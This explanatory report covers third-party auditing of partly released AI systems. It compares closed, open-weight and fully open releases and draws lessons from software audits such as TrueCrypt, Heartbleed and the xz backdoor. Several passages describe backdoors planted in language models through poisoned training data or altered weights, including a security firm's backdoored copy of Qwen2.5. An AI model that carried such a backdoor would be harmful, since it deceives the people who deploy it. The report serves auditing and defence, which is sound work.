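# Third-party auditing of partly released AI systems

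## What is released when an AI system is partly released, and what does an audit check?

A developer partly releases an AI system when it publishes some of the system's components and keeps the others private. It might publish the program code, the numbers the system learned in training, or only a report of its test results. Third-party auditors are people outside the developer who check claims about the system, and the components they have limit which claims they can check. From the learned numbers, for example, they can find out a lot about what a model can do but little about whose medical records it was trained on.

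Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are the clearest example. The developer designs an architecture, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Training code then feeds text through the function and repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the function predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well. The resulting values are the weights. Further training on a smaller set of examples turns this text predictor into an assistant. Serving code loads the weights onto a company's machines and uses them to answer users.

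Each part contributes something different to the behaviour that a user sees:

- The architecture fixes which calculations the model performs and in what order.
- Pre-training data, usually a huge collection of web pages, papers and code, supply general knowledge and command of language.
- Post-training data (model answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, graded exercises) shape how the model uses that knowledge, including what it refuses.
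- Training code turns data into weights, and its filters and schedules decide which documents count and how heavily.
- The weights hold what the model has learned and, together with the architecture, determine how likely each next token is.
- Serving code runs the weights for users, and differences in how it does the arithmetic can change an answer.
- Settings cover everything else that shapes output at run time, such as the system prompt (instructions that an operator places before the user's input), the rule for picking among likely tokens, filters and tools.
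- Documentation leaves behaviour untouched, but it holds the developer's own account of the other parts, and many of the claims that auditors test start there.

Several of these parts are made up of smaller ones. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained one family of models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and reasoning, then on long documents, and finally applied three kinds of post-training. A developer can publish the parts from any one stage and withhold those from the next.

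### Four kinds of release

The table gives the typical case for each kind of release; individual developers depart from it in both directions.

| Part | Closed model behind an interface | Published code without the production weights | Open-weight model without its data | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Withheld | Public, at least in outline | Public | Public |
| Training code | Withheld | Sometimes public | Usually withheld | Public |
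| Serving code | Withheld | Public, often with gaps | Public code can run the model; the developer's own may be private | Public code can run the model |
| Weights | Withheld | Withheld | Public | Public, with copies from partway through training |
| Pre-training data | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Public |
| Post-training data | Withheld | Withheld | Sometimes public | Public |
| Settings | Mostly withheld | Partly public | Suggested defaults; each host chooses its own | Suggested defaults; each host chooses its own |
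| Documentation | The developer's selection | Varies | Model card or technical report | Technical report, training logs, test code |

Anthropic's Claude is a closed model. The social network X has published code for its feed without the production weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an open-weight model. Everyday usage of these terms is looser. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* treats a model as open source when its source code is public, so it counts Kimi as both open-weight and open source.

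The usual example of a fully open model is the Olmo line from Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI. Olmo 3 has versions of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ettinger and colleagues released the exact token mixes they trained it on, the larger pools those mixes came from, checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from every stage, the training and data-cleaning code, the test suite and the training logs. Ai2 extended the 32-billion-parameter versions as Olmo 3.1 in December 2025. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, of 30 November 2026, added five small models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints in total.

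Training can be expensive to repeat even with every file. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 graphics processors, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Pre-training the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on a single machine with eight processors, so a university group could rerun that part of the training and compare results. However, findings from such a small model might not hold for a large one.

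The extra material lets auditors trace a behaviour back to its cause. Ai2 describes an example from Olmo's preference training, the stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This training improved the model's general abilities but also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, traced part of the change to individual published pairs in which the "better" answer complied and the "worse" one declined. Ai2 has an interest in telling this story, but nobody could have found those pairs by examining only the finished weights, which do not store them in readable form.

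Other developers now release on similar terms. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with a public list of all its training datasets, including versions and licences. In September 2026 the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released K2 Horizon, a family of models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* quotes IFM's founder calling the release a reference point for "a truly open model release".

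*Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict definition of a fully open model. It represents training as a graph in which the points are artifacts (datasets, weights) and the arrows are computations that turn some artifacts into others. A model is fully open only if every point and arrow upstream of it is public and free of proprietary dependencies. A model fine-tuned on public data fails if it started from open weights whose pre-training data are secret. The tracing has to stop somewhere, since web text leads back to millions of authors, and Lin and colleagues make a judgment to stop at datasets that researchers commonly accept. The rule also matters for Olmo, because part of its post-training data is synthetic and, on a strict reading, any model that wrote those examples belongs in the graph.

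### What an audit is

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes auditing as the systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria set in advance. It groups auditors by their relationship to the audited organisation. Internal auditors work for it, external auditors are independent but under contract to it, and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, are not commissioned by it.

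In this report, an audit is a test of a stated claim about a system, called the audit claim, by someone independent of the developer. An example is "The tool recommends men and women for interview at similar rates." New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to test a similar claim every year for automated hiring tools. "The model is safe" is too vague to be an audit claim because no particular observation would settle it.

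Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, gathers evidence, and rejects the presumption only if the evidence would be improbable if the presumption were true. The auditor chooses the threshold for "improbable" beforehand, which sets how often they will mistakenly reject a true presumption.

An audit's starting presumption determines whether a developer's claim needs evidence. Suppose a developer claims that its model complies with fewer than 1 in 100 harmful requests of a certain kind. An auditor presumes that the rate is at least 1%, tests 300 such requests drawn at random, and finds that the model complies with none. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the auditor can reject the presumption at the customary 5% threshold. If the rules instead presume that the developer is right,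 the claim stands even if the auditor runs no tests. The test result applies only to requests from the same pool, and the test would probably miss a rare phrase that unlocks the model.

### What the auditor can reach

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main levels of access. Each suits a different kind of question.

- Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and see outputs. Does the model's assessment of a job applicant change when only the applicant's name changes?
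- Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. When the model refused a request, how close did it come to answering?
- White-box access lets the auditor inspect and run the weights, watch the internal activations (the intermediate values that the model computes on the way to an answer) and train the model further. Does a little extra training bring out a dangerous skill that the model never shows when asked?
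- Outside-the-box access covers material about development and deployment, such as training data, source code and internal test results. Did the training data contain the exam questions on which the developer reports a high score?

Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, where an auditor can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy the weights. An auditor with this access can answer the question about the dangerous skill while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

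Outside-the-box access is separate from the other levels of access rather than above them. An auditor might have complete training records but no model to test, or the weights but none of the training data. A closed model gives the public black-box access and sometimes limited grey-box access. Published code gives some outside-the-box access. Open weights give everyone white-box access to the model, though not to the filters and prompts of any service built on it, and a fully open model adds most of the development record. Researchers disagree about how much access a sound audit needs. Cen and Alur would set black-box access as the minimum and add to it case by case, while Casper and colleagues want more than that wherever the stakes are high enough to need close scrutiny.

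### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the long-standing definition of open-source software, released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. An AI system meets the definition only if anyone may use, study, modify and share it, and its developer supplies what people need to modify it: the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information".

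Data information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. It includes a complete description of all the training data (their origin and scope, and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them), a list of the publicly available data with directions for finding them, and a list of data obtainable from third parties, if need be for a fee. The text of the Definition stops short of demanding the data themselves. A firmer rule appears in the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, which divides training data into four classes:

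- Developers must share open data, which the law allows them to pass on.
- For public data, such as web pages that anyone can inspect while they remain online, they must give full details of where to find them.
- For data that others can obtain, including by paying, they must do the same.
- For data that they cannot share, such as patient records, they must give a description so detailed that a hospital could assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients.

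The OSI defends the last class mainly on legal grounds. Many laws permit training on data but restrict sharing it, and data that is in the public domain in one country may not be in another. The OSI argues that requiring the release of all training data would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche and exclude it from medicine. It also rejects the comparison between training data and source code, because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily use the original data.

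Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reports that some critics find this too weak. They say that nobody can fully reproduce a model without fully public data, and that transparency and security suffer too. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) similarly argues that the freedom to study a model takes more than its weights, because studying it involves understanding its training data or procedures. This objection is strong for an auditor. A description of withheld patient records may help an auditor judge whether a model is likely to serve some groups badly, but it cannot establish whether a particular person's record was among them or whether the description is true. The term "substantially equivalent" is also loose enough that a rebuilt model could behave differently without proving the developer wrong.

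The opposite complaint is that a pass-or-fail test is too blunt. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, told ITPro in *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say* that the OSI should have helped to define a spectrum instead of a "one size fits all" rule. The OSI's own trial of the Definition partly supports his view. Volunteers passed five models or model families, including an earlier OLMo, and failed Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral. Anyone who accepts Meta's terms can inspect Llama 2's weights, yet it gets the same result as a model that nobody outside its developer can open. BLOOM and Falcon would probably have passed with different licence terms, which matter more to a company building on a model than to someone examining it. The OSI does not review individual systems, so a developer that uses the label is assessing its own compliance.

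### Openness rankings

Some rankings try to place models on a spectrum of openness. The *Openness Index* from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, awards up to 6 points for availability (access to the model and the terms of its licence) and up to 12 for transparency about data, methods and training code, then rescales the total to 100. A model with freely usable weights and no disclosure about its training would score 33. The index averages the marks for pre-training and post-training data, so a developer that publishes all of one and none of the other can get the same score as a developer that half-discloses both. The component scores are therefore more useful to auditors than the total. According to the *Openness Index Methodology*, Artificial Analysis relies on developers' own public information, so the index measures how much they disclose without checking whether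 it is true.

A small team of academics and volunteers maintains the European Open Source AI Index, which grades base-model data and fine-tuning data separately. Blankvoort (2026) explains in *Assessing data transparency* that this is because developers often publish their fine-tuning data but keep the base model's data proprietary. The index recognises four forms of disclosure (a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method, the full dataset) and accepts any one of them as satisfactory. A list of sources may be enough to check rights to the material, but checking whether test questions leaked into training requires the dataset itself.

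Stanford's index grades companies instead of models, and it covers a broader range of disclosures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may come from changes to the index, since the 2025 edition added new indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Companies tended to score poorly on training data in all three editions, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points in 2025 for basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, even though Mistral has published the weights of several of its models.

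## What do open-source security auditors do, and which of their practices carry over to AI?

An openness ranking records what a developer has disclosed, whether or not it is true. Open-source auditors have spent decades working out how to check such disclosures. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs. Open-source projects publish the source, but most users only download the binary. An auditor therefore needs to check both that the source is sound and that the binary came from it.

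### Five practices

- In public review, anyone may read the source and report flaws. A reader who finds a flaw can prove it by pointing to the line. If nobody reports anything, that proves very little, because perhaps nobody has looked.
- In a commissioned audit, a project or its supporters pay specialists to examine one version for a fixed time. In a good report the auditors identify that version exactly, usually by its hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes). They list which parts they examined and which they left out, rate the severity of each flaw, and record or recommend a fix. This is evidence about those parts of that version only.
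- A reproducible build lets outsiders check the step from source to binary. Under Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build qualifies if any party with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate the binary bit for bit. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* reserves the word "verified" for builds that someone independent has in fact repeated. A match shows that nobody slipped anything in between source and binary, but the source itself may still be bad.
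- To sign a release, a developer combines the file's hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the result with a matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone who held the secret key approved exactly this file.
- A software bill of materials is a list of the components inside a program, with their versions. When researchers find a flaw in a component, companies can search their lists for it. The supplier writes the list, so by itself it is a claim that still needs checking.

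### The TrueCrypt audit

TrueCrypt was a popular free program for encrypting disks, written by anonymous developers. In 2013, after revelations that the US National Security Agency had worked to weaken encryption, users asked whether TrueCrypt contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for someone who knows the trigger. Reading the source code could not settle this. An earlier analysis of version 7.0a had found that the Windows program filled part of each encrypted volume's header with random-looking bytes, which could have been a second copy of the key, locked with a backdoor password. The source code ruled that out, but only if the Windows program had been built from it, which nobody had shown.

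In October 2013, Xavier de Carné de Carnavalet of Concordia University announced that he had completed the missing step by compiling the official source and matching the official binaries of three major versions. Worcel (2013) quotes the announcement in *Re: How I Compiled TrueCrypt For Windows and Matched the Official Binaries*. According to the announcement's short list of questions and answers, the match meant that any backdoor had to be in the source, assuming that one trusted the compiler, but it did not mean that TrueCrypt was safe.

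The later paper, *Challenges and Implications of Verifiable Builds for Security-Critical Open-Source Software* (De Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan, 2014), describes the match more carefully. It reports a "close match" for the sixteen most recent Windows versions, up to 7.1a, and attributes all remaining differences to details that vary between compilations. The builds are therefore not bit-for-bit reproducible, and readers have to accept the explanation of the differences. The abstract also calls the official binaries "backdoor-free", which goes too far, because a backdoor in the source code would also be present in any rebuild.

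Someone still had to read TrueCrypt's source code, so the Open Crypto Audit Project, whose contacts were Kenneth White and the cryptographer Matthew Green, commissioned two reviews of version 7.1a. *Open Crypto Audit Project TrueCrypt Security Assessment* (Junestam and Guigo, 2014) covered the code that starts the computer and the part that runs inside Windows. *Open Crypto Audit Project TrueCrypt Cryptographic Review* (Balducci, Devlin and Ritter, 2015) covered the encryption.

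| | Phase I, February 2014 | Phase II, March 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Two engineers from iSEC Partners | Three engineers from NCC Group |
| Examined | Bootloader, setup process, Windows kernel driver | Encryption routines, key derivation, volume headers, random numbers |
| Left out | Cryptographic analysis, hidden containers, Linux and Mac versions | Hidden volumes, lesser-used ciphers, in-place encryption |
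| Findings | 4 medium, 4 low, 3 informational | 2 high, 1 low, 1 of undetermined severity |

The first report listed no high-severity flaws in version 7.1a, but a report a year later listed two in the same version. The reports don't conflict, because the first team had stated that its scope excluded cryptography.

The auditors rated each flaw separately for severity and for how hard it would be to exploit, and gave an example of an attack and a remedy. The phase I team found, for instance, that TrueCrypt turned passwords into keys with only 1,000 or 2,000 rounds of computation, too few to slow down someone guessing passwords. The most serious flaw found in phase II affected the random numbers used to create the master key. In unusual Windows configurations, TrueCrypt's request for these numbers could fail, and the program would continue without warning, using poor substitutes such as the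 number Windows assigned to the running program. An attacker might then be able to guess the key.

Neither team found evidence of a deliberate backdoor in the parts it examined, and Green calls TrueCrypt relatively well designed in his summary, *truecrypt report* (2015). But neither team systematically compared the binary with the source. Junestam and Guigo did not attempt a reproducible build, and they noted that following the existing instructions required a compiler from 1993. A user who wanted assurance about the downloaded Windows program needed both the rebuild and the audits, which still gave no assurance about the parts that both teams left out.

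SecurityWeek reported that the developers abandoned TrueCrypt in May 2014, shortly after phase I, and warned users that it was not secure. Outsiders therefore had to make any repairs in successor projects. The published report was still useful. Junestam and Guigo had recorded the hash of the source archive they reviewed, so White could later confirm that preserved copies matched it, according to a comment on Slashdot's *Auditors Release Verified Repositories of TrueCrypt*. Researchers at a Fraunhofer institute also consulted the phase I auditors about whether attackers could exploit the memory flaws in the phase I report, when writing *Security Analysis of TrueCrypt* (2015) for BSI, Germany's information security agency.

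### Heartbleed: public code that few people read

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts much of the traffic on the web. For about two years, until April 2014, it contained a flaw known as Heartbleed. To keep a connection open, a computer could send the server a short message to echo, along with the message's length. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length against the real one, so an attacker could send almost nothing, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive whatever was next in the server's memory. Communications of the ACM reports that one researcher needed 100,000 requests to extract a server's private key this way, and another needed 2.5 million.

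Anyone could have read the faulty code in those two years. The Register (2014) suggested that, in a code base of 429,699 lines, perhaps only two people had studied it before others adopted it: the programmer who wrote it and the one who accepted it. The foundation behind OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, plus consulting income. A formal audit would have cost at least $100,000, according to HuffPost. Steve Marquess of the foundation told Communications of the ACM that visible code doesn't help if nobody has the time or inclination to look at it.

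Automated tools did not make up for the missing readers. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, explains why several common methods failed:

- Most tools that scan source code rely on rules of thumb, and OpenSSL's tangled code defeated them.
- Developers mostly tested what happened with correct input, whereas an attacker sends incorrect input.
- Coverage tools tell developers which lines their tests have never run. Here the problem was a check that nobody had written.

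A team at Google found Heartbleed by reading the source code, and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it separately by fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed input. The fix took a few lines. Publishing the code did let outsiders find the flaw and check the fix, but very late. A developer who offers published AI code as evidence of safety should be able to say who has examined it and how.

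### The xz backdoor: an archive that differed from the repository

In March 2024 Andres Freund noticed that remote logins on his Linux test systems were taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz, a widely used compression package, and concluded in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that someone had planted a backdoor in the project itself. It was in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released in late February and on 9 March, according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024).

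The attacker had split the backdoor in two. Most of it was in the public repository, which holds the project's source and history, scrambled inside files that looked like test data. The line that triggered it appeared only in the release archives, the packaged source from which Linux distributions build their software. When a distribution compiled the archive, a script unpacked the hidden code and inserted it into the library. The script did this only under certain conditions, such as during the build of a Debian or RPM package, which Freund thought was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. The inserted code then intercepted a function that the login server uses to check keys. Freund had not finished analysing the code, but he expected it to let an attacker in.

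Someone reading the repository would have seen some odd test files and no way to activate them. Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the extra line. A reproducible build from the archive would not have helped, because the standard definition allows a source archive to count as the source, and two people who compiled this one the same way would have got the same compromised library. Checking signatures might not have helped either. In a reply to Freund's post, Liguori (2024) inferred that the attacker had access to the project's signing key, and if so, the bad releases could have carried valid signatures. The backdoor's behaviour gave it away before most distributions had adopted the affected versions.

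### Thompson's compiler

Even a faithful build from clean source can produce a compromised program. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, describes how to do it in three steps:

1. Change the source of the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the computer's login program, it adds a second password that opens any account. Anyone who reads the compiler's source will notice this.
2. Add another change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both changes into the result.
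3. Compile this source once, install the resulting binary as the official compiler, and delete both changes from the source.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, but the installed compiler puts both changes back each time someone rebuilds the compiler with it. Two honest people who used it to rebuild the login program would get identical binaries, both with the extra password. This is why de Carné de Carnavalet had to assume a trustworthy compiler. Thompson thought attackers could use the same trick at lower levels, down to the code built into the hardware, where it would be even harder to detect.

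His lecture also has a harmless example of the same effect. A programmer adds the numerical code for a special character to the compiler's source, compiles it once, and then removes the number. Later versions of the compiler still handle the character correctly, although the number is no longer in their source. Thompson called this as close to a learning program as he had seen. This is normal for trained AI models, since almost nothing that a model has learned appears in its code.

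### Training code without its data

The source code and compiler determine what an ordinary program does, but what a trained model does also depends on its training data. For example, a small spam filter takes a word and divides the share of spam messages that contain it by the share of ordinary messages that do. If the ratio is above 1, the filter flags new messages containing the word. Two companies run this same code on different training sets, each with 10 spam and 10 ordinary messages.

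| Training set | Spam containing "free" | Ordinary messages containing "free" | Ratio | New message containing "free" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8 | Flagged |
| B | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 | Passed |

Two companies run message filters whose code is identical down to its hash. When a colleague writes "Free lunch on Friday", the first company's filter blocks the message and the second's delivers it. Reviewers would find no bug in the code, and a reproducible build or a valid signature would confirm only that both companies have the same code. The audit claim "This filter does not block invitations to free events" is true only of the second filter, and an auditor can't tell from the code which filter they have.

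From the learned ratio, which stands for the weights in this example, the auditor could predict the verdict but could not tell where the ratio came from. Set B might be the inbox of a charity that runs free events, or a spammer might have planted messages in it. This filter also has only one learned number, whose meaning is obvious, while a large language model has billions of unlabeled ones.

Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, lists what together determines a trained model's behaviour: the training code, the data, hyperparameters (choices such as how large each adjustment to the weights is), the random numbers drawn during training, the software tools, the hardware, and the resulting weights. An outsider who has only the code, only the data or only the weights cannot rebuild the model, or even check that the published weights came from the procedure the developer describes.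 Hatta argues that because nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, auditors have to check the process by confirming that the claimed inputs produce the claimed result.

### Why a second training run gives different weights

The AI equivalent of a reproducible build would be to publish everything, let an auditor repeat the training, and compare hashes of the two models. For large models, the hashes would almost never match, mainly because of rounding differences.

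Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Training involves vast numbers of such sums. A graphics processor splits each one across thousands of parallel lanes, and different chips combine the pieces in different orders.

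*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other causes. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Some chips treat extremely small numbers as zero. The same seed yields different random numbers on different makes of processor, and changing the number of machines can change the order of the training data. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so small differences carry forward.

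The rerun therefore produces a slightly different model, and the auditor can't be sure whether rounding or interference caused the difference. A few planted documents can be enough to create a backdoor, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, so a near match is weaker evidence than it looks. Publishing more files doesn't solve this. Hatta notes that the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework requires 17 components, including raw datasets and log files, but that meeting this requirement does not guarantee that anyone could rebuild the same weights.

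Engineers can remove these differences, though doing so can slow the system down. Hatta cites one team that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly, and the US Software Engineering Institute's view that people overstate the problem. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a frontier model, as deterministic from end to end. It also reports that rewriting the code that runs models to keep the sums in a fixed order reduced the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20% in one case. But a system that gives the same result every time on the developer's machines may give a different one on an auditor's, and an auditor without the training data cannot rerun the training in any case.

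OPEN-1B, a 1.61-billion-parameter model from the company Gensyn, is an attempt at a fully reproducible build. Donaghy and colleagues made every calculation run in the same fixed order on several kinds of hardware. They released the full pre-training dataset, the code, and the weights saved every 100 steps. An auditor can use these to replay any single training step on one ordinary computer and check that the result matches bit for bit. Nobody could replay the whole run that way, so the plan is for many volunteers to certify different steps.

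Volunteers would have to replay all the steps, or nearly all. If they picked steps at random and replayed 90% of them, a single falsified step would have a one in ten chance of being missed. A complete replay would prove that these data and this code produced these weights, much as the TrueCrypt rebuild showed that the binary came from its source. Someone would still need to examine the data for planted or harmful material.

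### What carries over, and what a signature leaves unproved

Audit reports carry over to AI with some changes. An auditor who has the weights can identify the version by its hash, as Junestam and Guigo did with the TrueCrypt source, and can list what they tested and left out. An auditor of a closed model may have only a product name and a date to identify it. Fixes to a model are also harder to review than fixes to code. Anyone could read the few lines that repaired Heartbleed, but further training may alter weights throughout a model and leave no readable record of what else has changed, so the auditors would need to repeat their tests on the new version.

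An AI bill of materials lists the models and datasets behind a system as well as its software. Two common software formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets. If researchers find planted material in a dataset, companies can look for the models trained on it, provided that each developer along the chain kept an honest list. This is often hard to check. A scanner can frequently detect a known library inside a program, but an outsider trying to confirm a list of private training datasets mostly has to rely on the developer's word.

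Signing needs the least adaptation because weights are ordinary files. A developer can hash every file in a model and sign the list of hashes, which makes a change to even one weight detectable. This matters for open-weight models because anyone can alter one and pass it on. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 using a public dataset and a rented processor. That copy would fail a check against a signature from the original developer.

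In October 2026 guidance summarised by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior". A company should first check the signature to confirm that it received the file the developer published, and only then test what the model does. If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk. Checking the signature first makes sense because test results for one file are of little use if the company installs another. But both steps are necessary, because in the xz case a valid signature could have reassured everyone who checked it, and odd behaviour exposed the attack.

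A valid signature on a model proves that someone used the signing key to sign that exact file. It does not prove that the key holder was honest or still controlled the key. It is also not evidence about the training data. If someone planted a backdoor before the developer signed the model, the backdoored version will still pass the signature check. The signature does not cover the system prompt, filters and other settings that a host adds later, unless the developer signed those too. People who use a model through a company's website never receive the file, so they cannot check its signature. To learn which model is answering them, they would need something like attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software it has loaded.

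## What can be learned from published code when the trained weights are withheld?

X, formerly Twitter, uses a program on its own servers to pick posts for the For You feed, which opens by default in the app. X has published much of the program's code in four major releases since 2023, but not the trained model that ranks the posts. An auditor can therefore read many of the feed's rules but cannot work out what any particular user will see.

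### Four releases

Twitter made the first release on 31 March 2023. It covered how the feed gathered, scored and filtered posts, and how much each reaction counted. According to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, a like counted as half a retweet, a reply counted as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered counted as 75. CSMaP also found that the model weights, the data and some key parameters were missing. A programmer who had examined the code told Fortune (2023) that "the actual magic" was in machine-learning models, and that Twitter had not released the trained versions.

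The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University warned that platforms change their scoring numbers often, so Twitter's list would stay useful only if the company kept it current. Twitter updated the list once soon afterwards, but by January 2026 Social Media Today judged that X had not kept Elon Musk's promise of continuing updates.

On 10 January 2026 Musk, who owns X, promised to publish a new version of the code within seven days and further updates every four weeks, with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land (2026). The code came out on 20 January. By then X had rebuilt the feed around a model based on Grok, xAI's language model. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that this time X left out the numbers for each reaction, citing "security reasons".

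X's notes on its next major release (X, 2026) are dated 15 May, more than sixteen weeks later. They list a script that runs the whole process, a small trained model to try it with, the code that places advertisements, and Grox, a service that sorts posts into categories and looks for spam and rule-breaking. The release still did not include the scoring numbers.

X's release on 13 August made the public code 10 to 15 times larger. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes TechCrunch's report that the release included the model configuration, the filters and the parameters that weigh different signals. X also introduced a page called Under the Hood, where some users can download a record of the labels that X has put on their accounts and posts. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the systems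 that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules. X said spammers could use them to get around the rules. X also withheld the full-size ranking model and its training data.

### How a post reaches the feed

X's May notes describe what happens when a user opens the feed:

1. The system looks up the user's recent activity and the accounts they follow.
2. It collects candidate posts from two main sources. Thunder supplies recent posts from followed accounts. Phoenix, the machine-learning part of the system, searches the rest of X. It turns the user's history into one list of numbers and each post into another, then picks the posts whose numbers match the user's most closely.
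3. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts containing words that the user has muted.
4. A second Phoenix model estimates how likely this user is to take each of many actions on each remaining post, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. This model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots.
5. Scoring code multiplies each probability by a fixed number and adds up the results.
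6. Further code adjusts the scores, for example to stop one author from filling the feed.
7. The system takes the highest-scoring posts, and a last filter removes any that X has deleted or classed as spam, violence or gore.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of the August code, gives the number of candidates at each stage. A few thousand go in, 50 remain after scoring, and the user gets 35. The other 15 are spares in case the last filter removes some.

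Step 5 is a short formula:

score = Σ (weightᵢ × probability of actionᵢ)

The fixed numbers in this formula are scoring weights, which X's staff set and which anyone can now read in a configuration file. They are different from the model weights, which Phoenix learned in training and uses to produce the probabilities. News that X had "published the weights" in August was true only of the scoring weights.

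### What the formula leaves open

Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists the August scoring weights. A like counts 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, and copying the link to a post 20. The negative weights are larger in magnitude, at −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for a report.

Suppose the system is comparing two posts for one user and scores them only on likes, replies and reports. Each cell shows the model's probability for that action and what it adds to the score.

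| | Like (0.5) | Reply (5) | Report (−234) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 → 0.050 | 0.01 → 0.050 | 0.0001 → −0.023 | 0.077 |
| Post B | 0.04 → 0.020 | 0.02 → 0.100 | 0.0005 → −0.117 | 0.003 |
| Post B, with a lower report estimate | 0.04 → 0.020 | 0.02 → 0.100 | 0.0001 → −0.023 | 0.097 |

Post A easily outranks post B if the model's estimate of the chance that the user will report B is 5 in 10,000, but B outranks A if the estimate is 1 in 10,000. The order flips at a little under 2 in 10,000. An auditor can't tell from the published code whether the estimate is above or below that threshold, because only the production model supplies it. Watching the user wouldn't reveal the estimate either, since one person seeing one post either reports it or doesn't.

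As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, the formula uses only the chance that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not how many people already have. For a report, that chance is usually tiny. Many people misread the figures 234 and 0.5 in August, and a claim spread that one report cancels out 468 likes because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468.

The scoring weights are also a poor guide to what X values. According to a code comment mentioned in both walk-throughs, the weights account for how often people take each action, so rarer actions get larger weights. This may be why muting an author counts for more than blocking them, even though blocking seems more serious.

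The code supports conditional claims, such as those about the adjustments in step 6. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the system multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. These percentages fit the two settings that Foreground Digital lists, a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25. Each further post keeps the 25% floor plus a share of the other 75% that halves every time. Because of the 0.75 multiplier, if the model makes identical predictions for two original posts, one from a followed account and one from a stranger, the first will score a third higher at this stage. An auditor can establish this by reading the code, but not how often the model makes identical predictions for followed accounts and strangers.

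### What a small demonstration model adds

The model that X released in May lets outsiders run the ranking code without training anything. X describes it as having two transformer layers, four attention heads and embeddings (lists of numbers representing users and posts) of 256 numbers each. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026), a reading of the code on the day after the August release, gives the number of layers only as "a few". It adds that the repository's documentation describes the production model as having more layers and wider embeddings but gives no figures.

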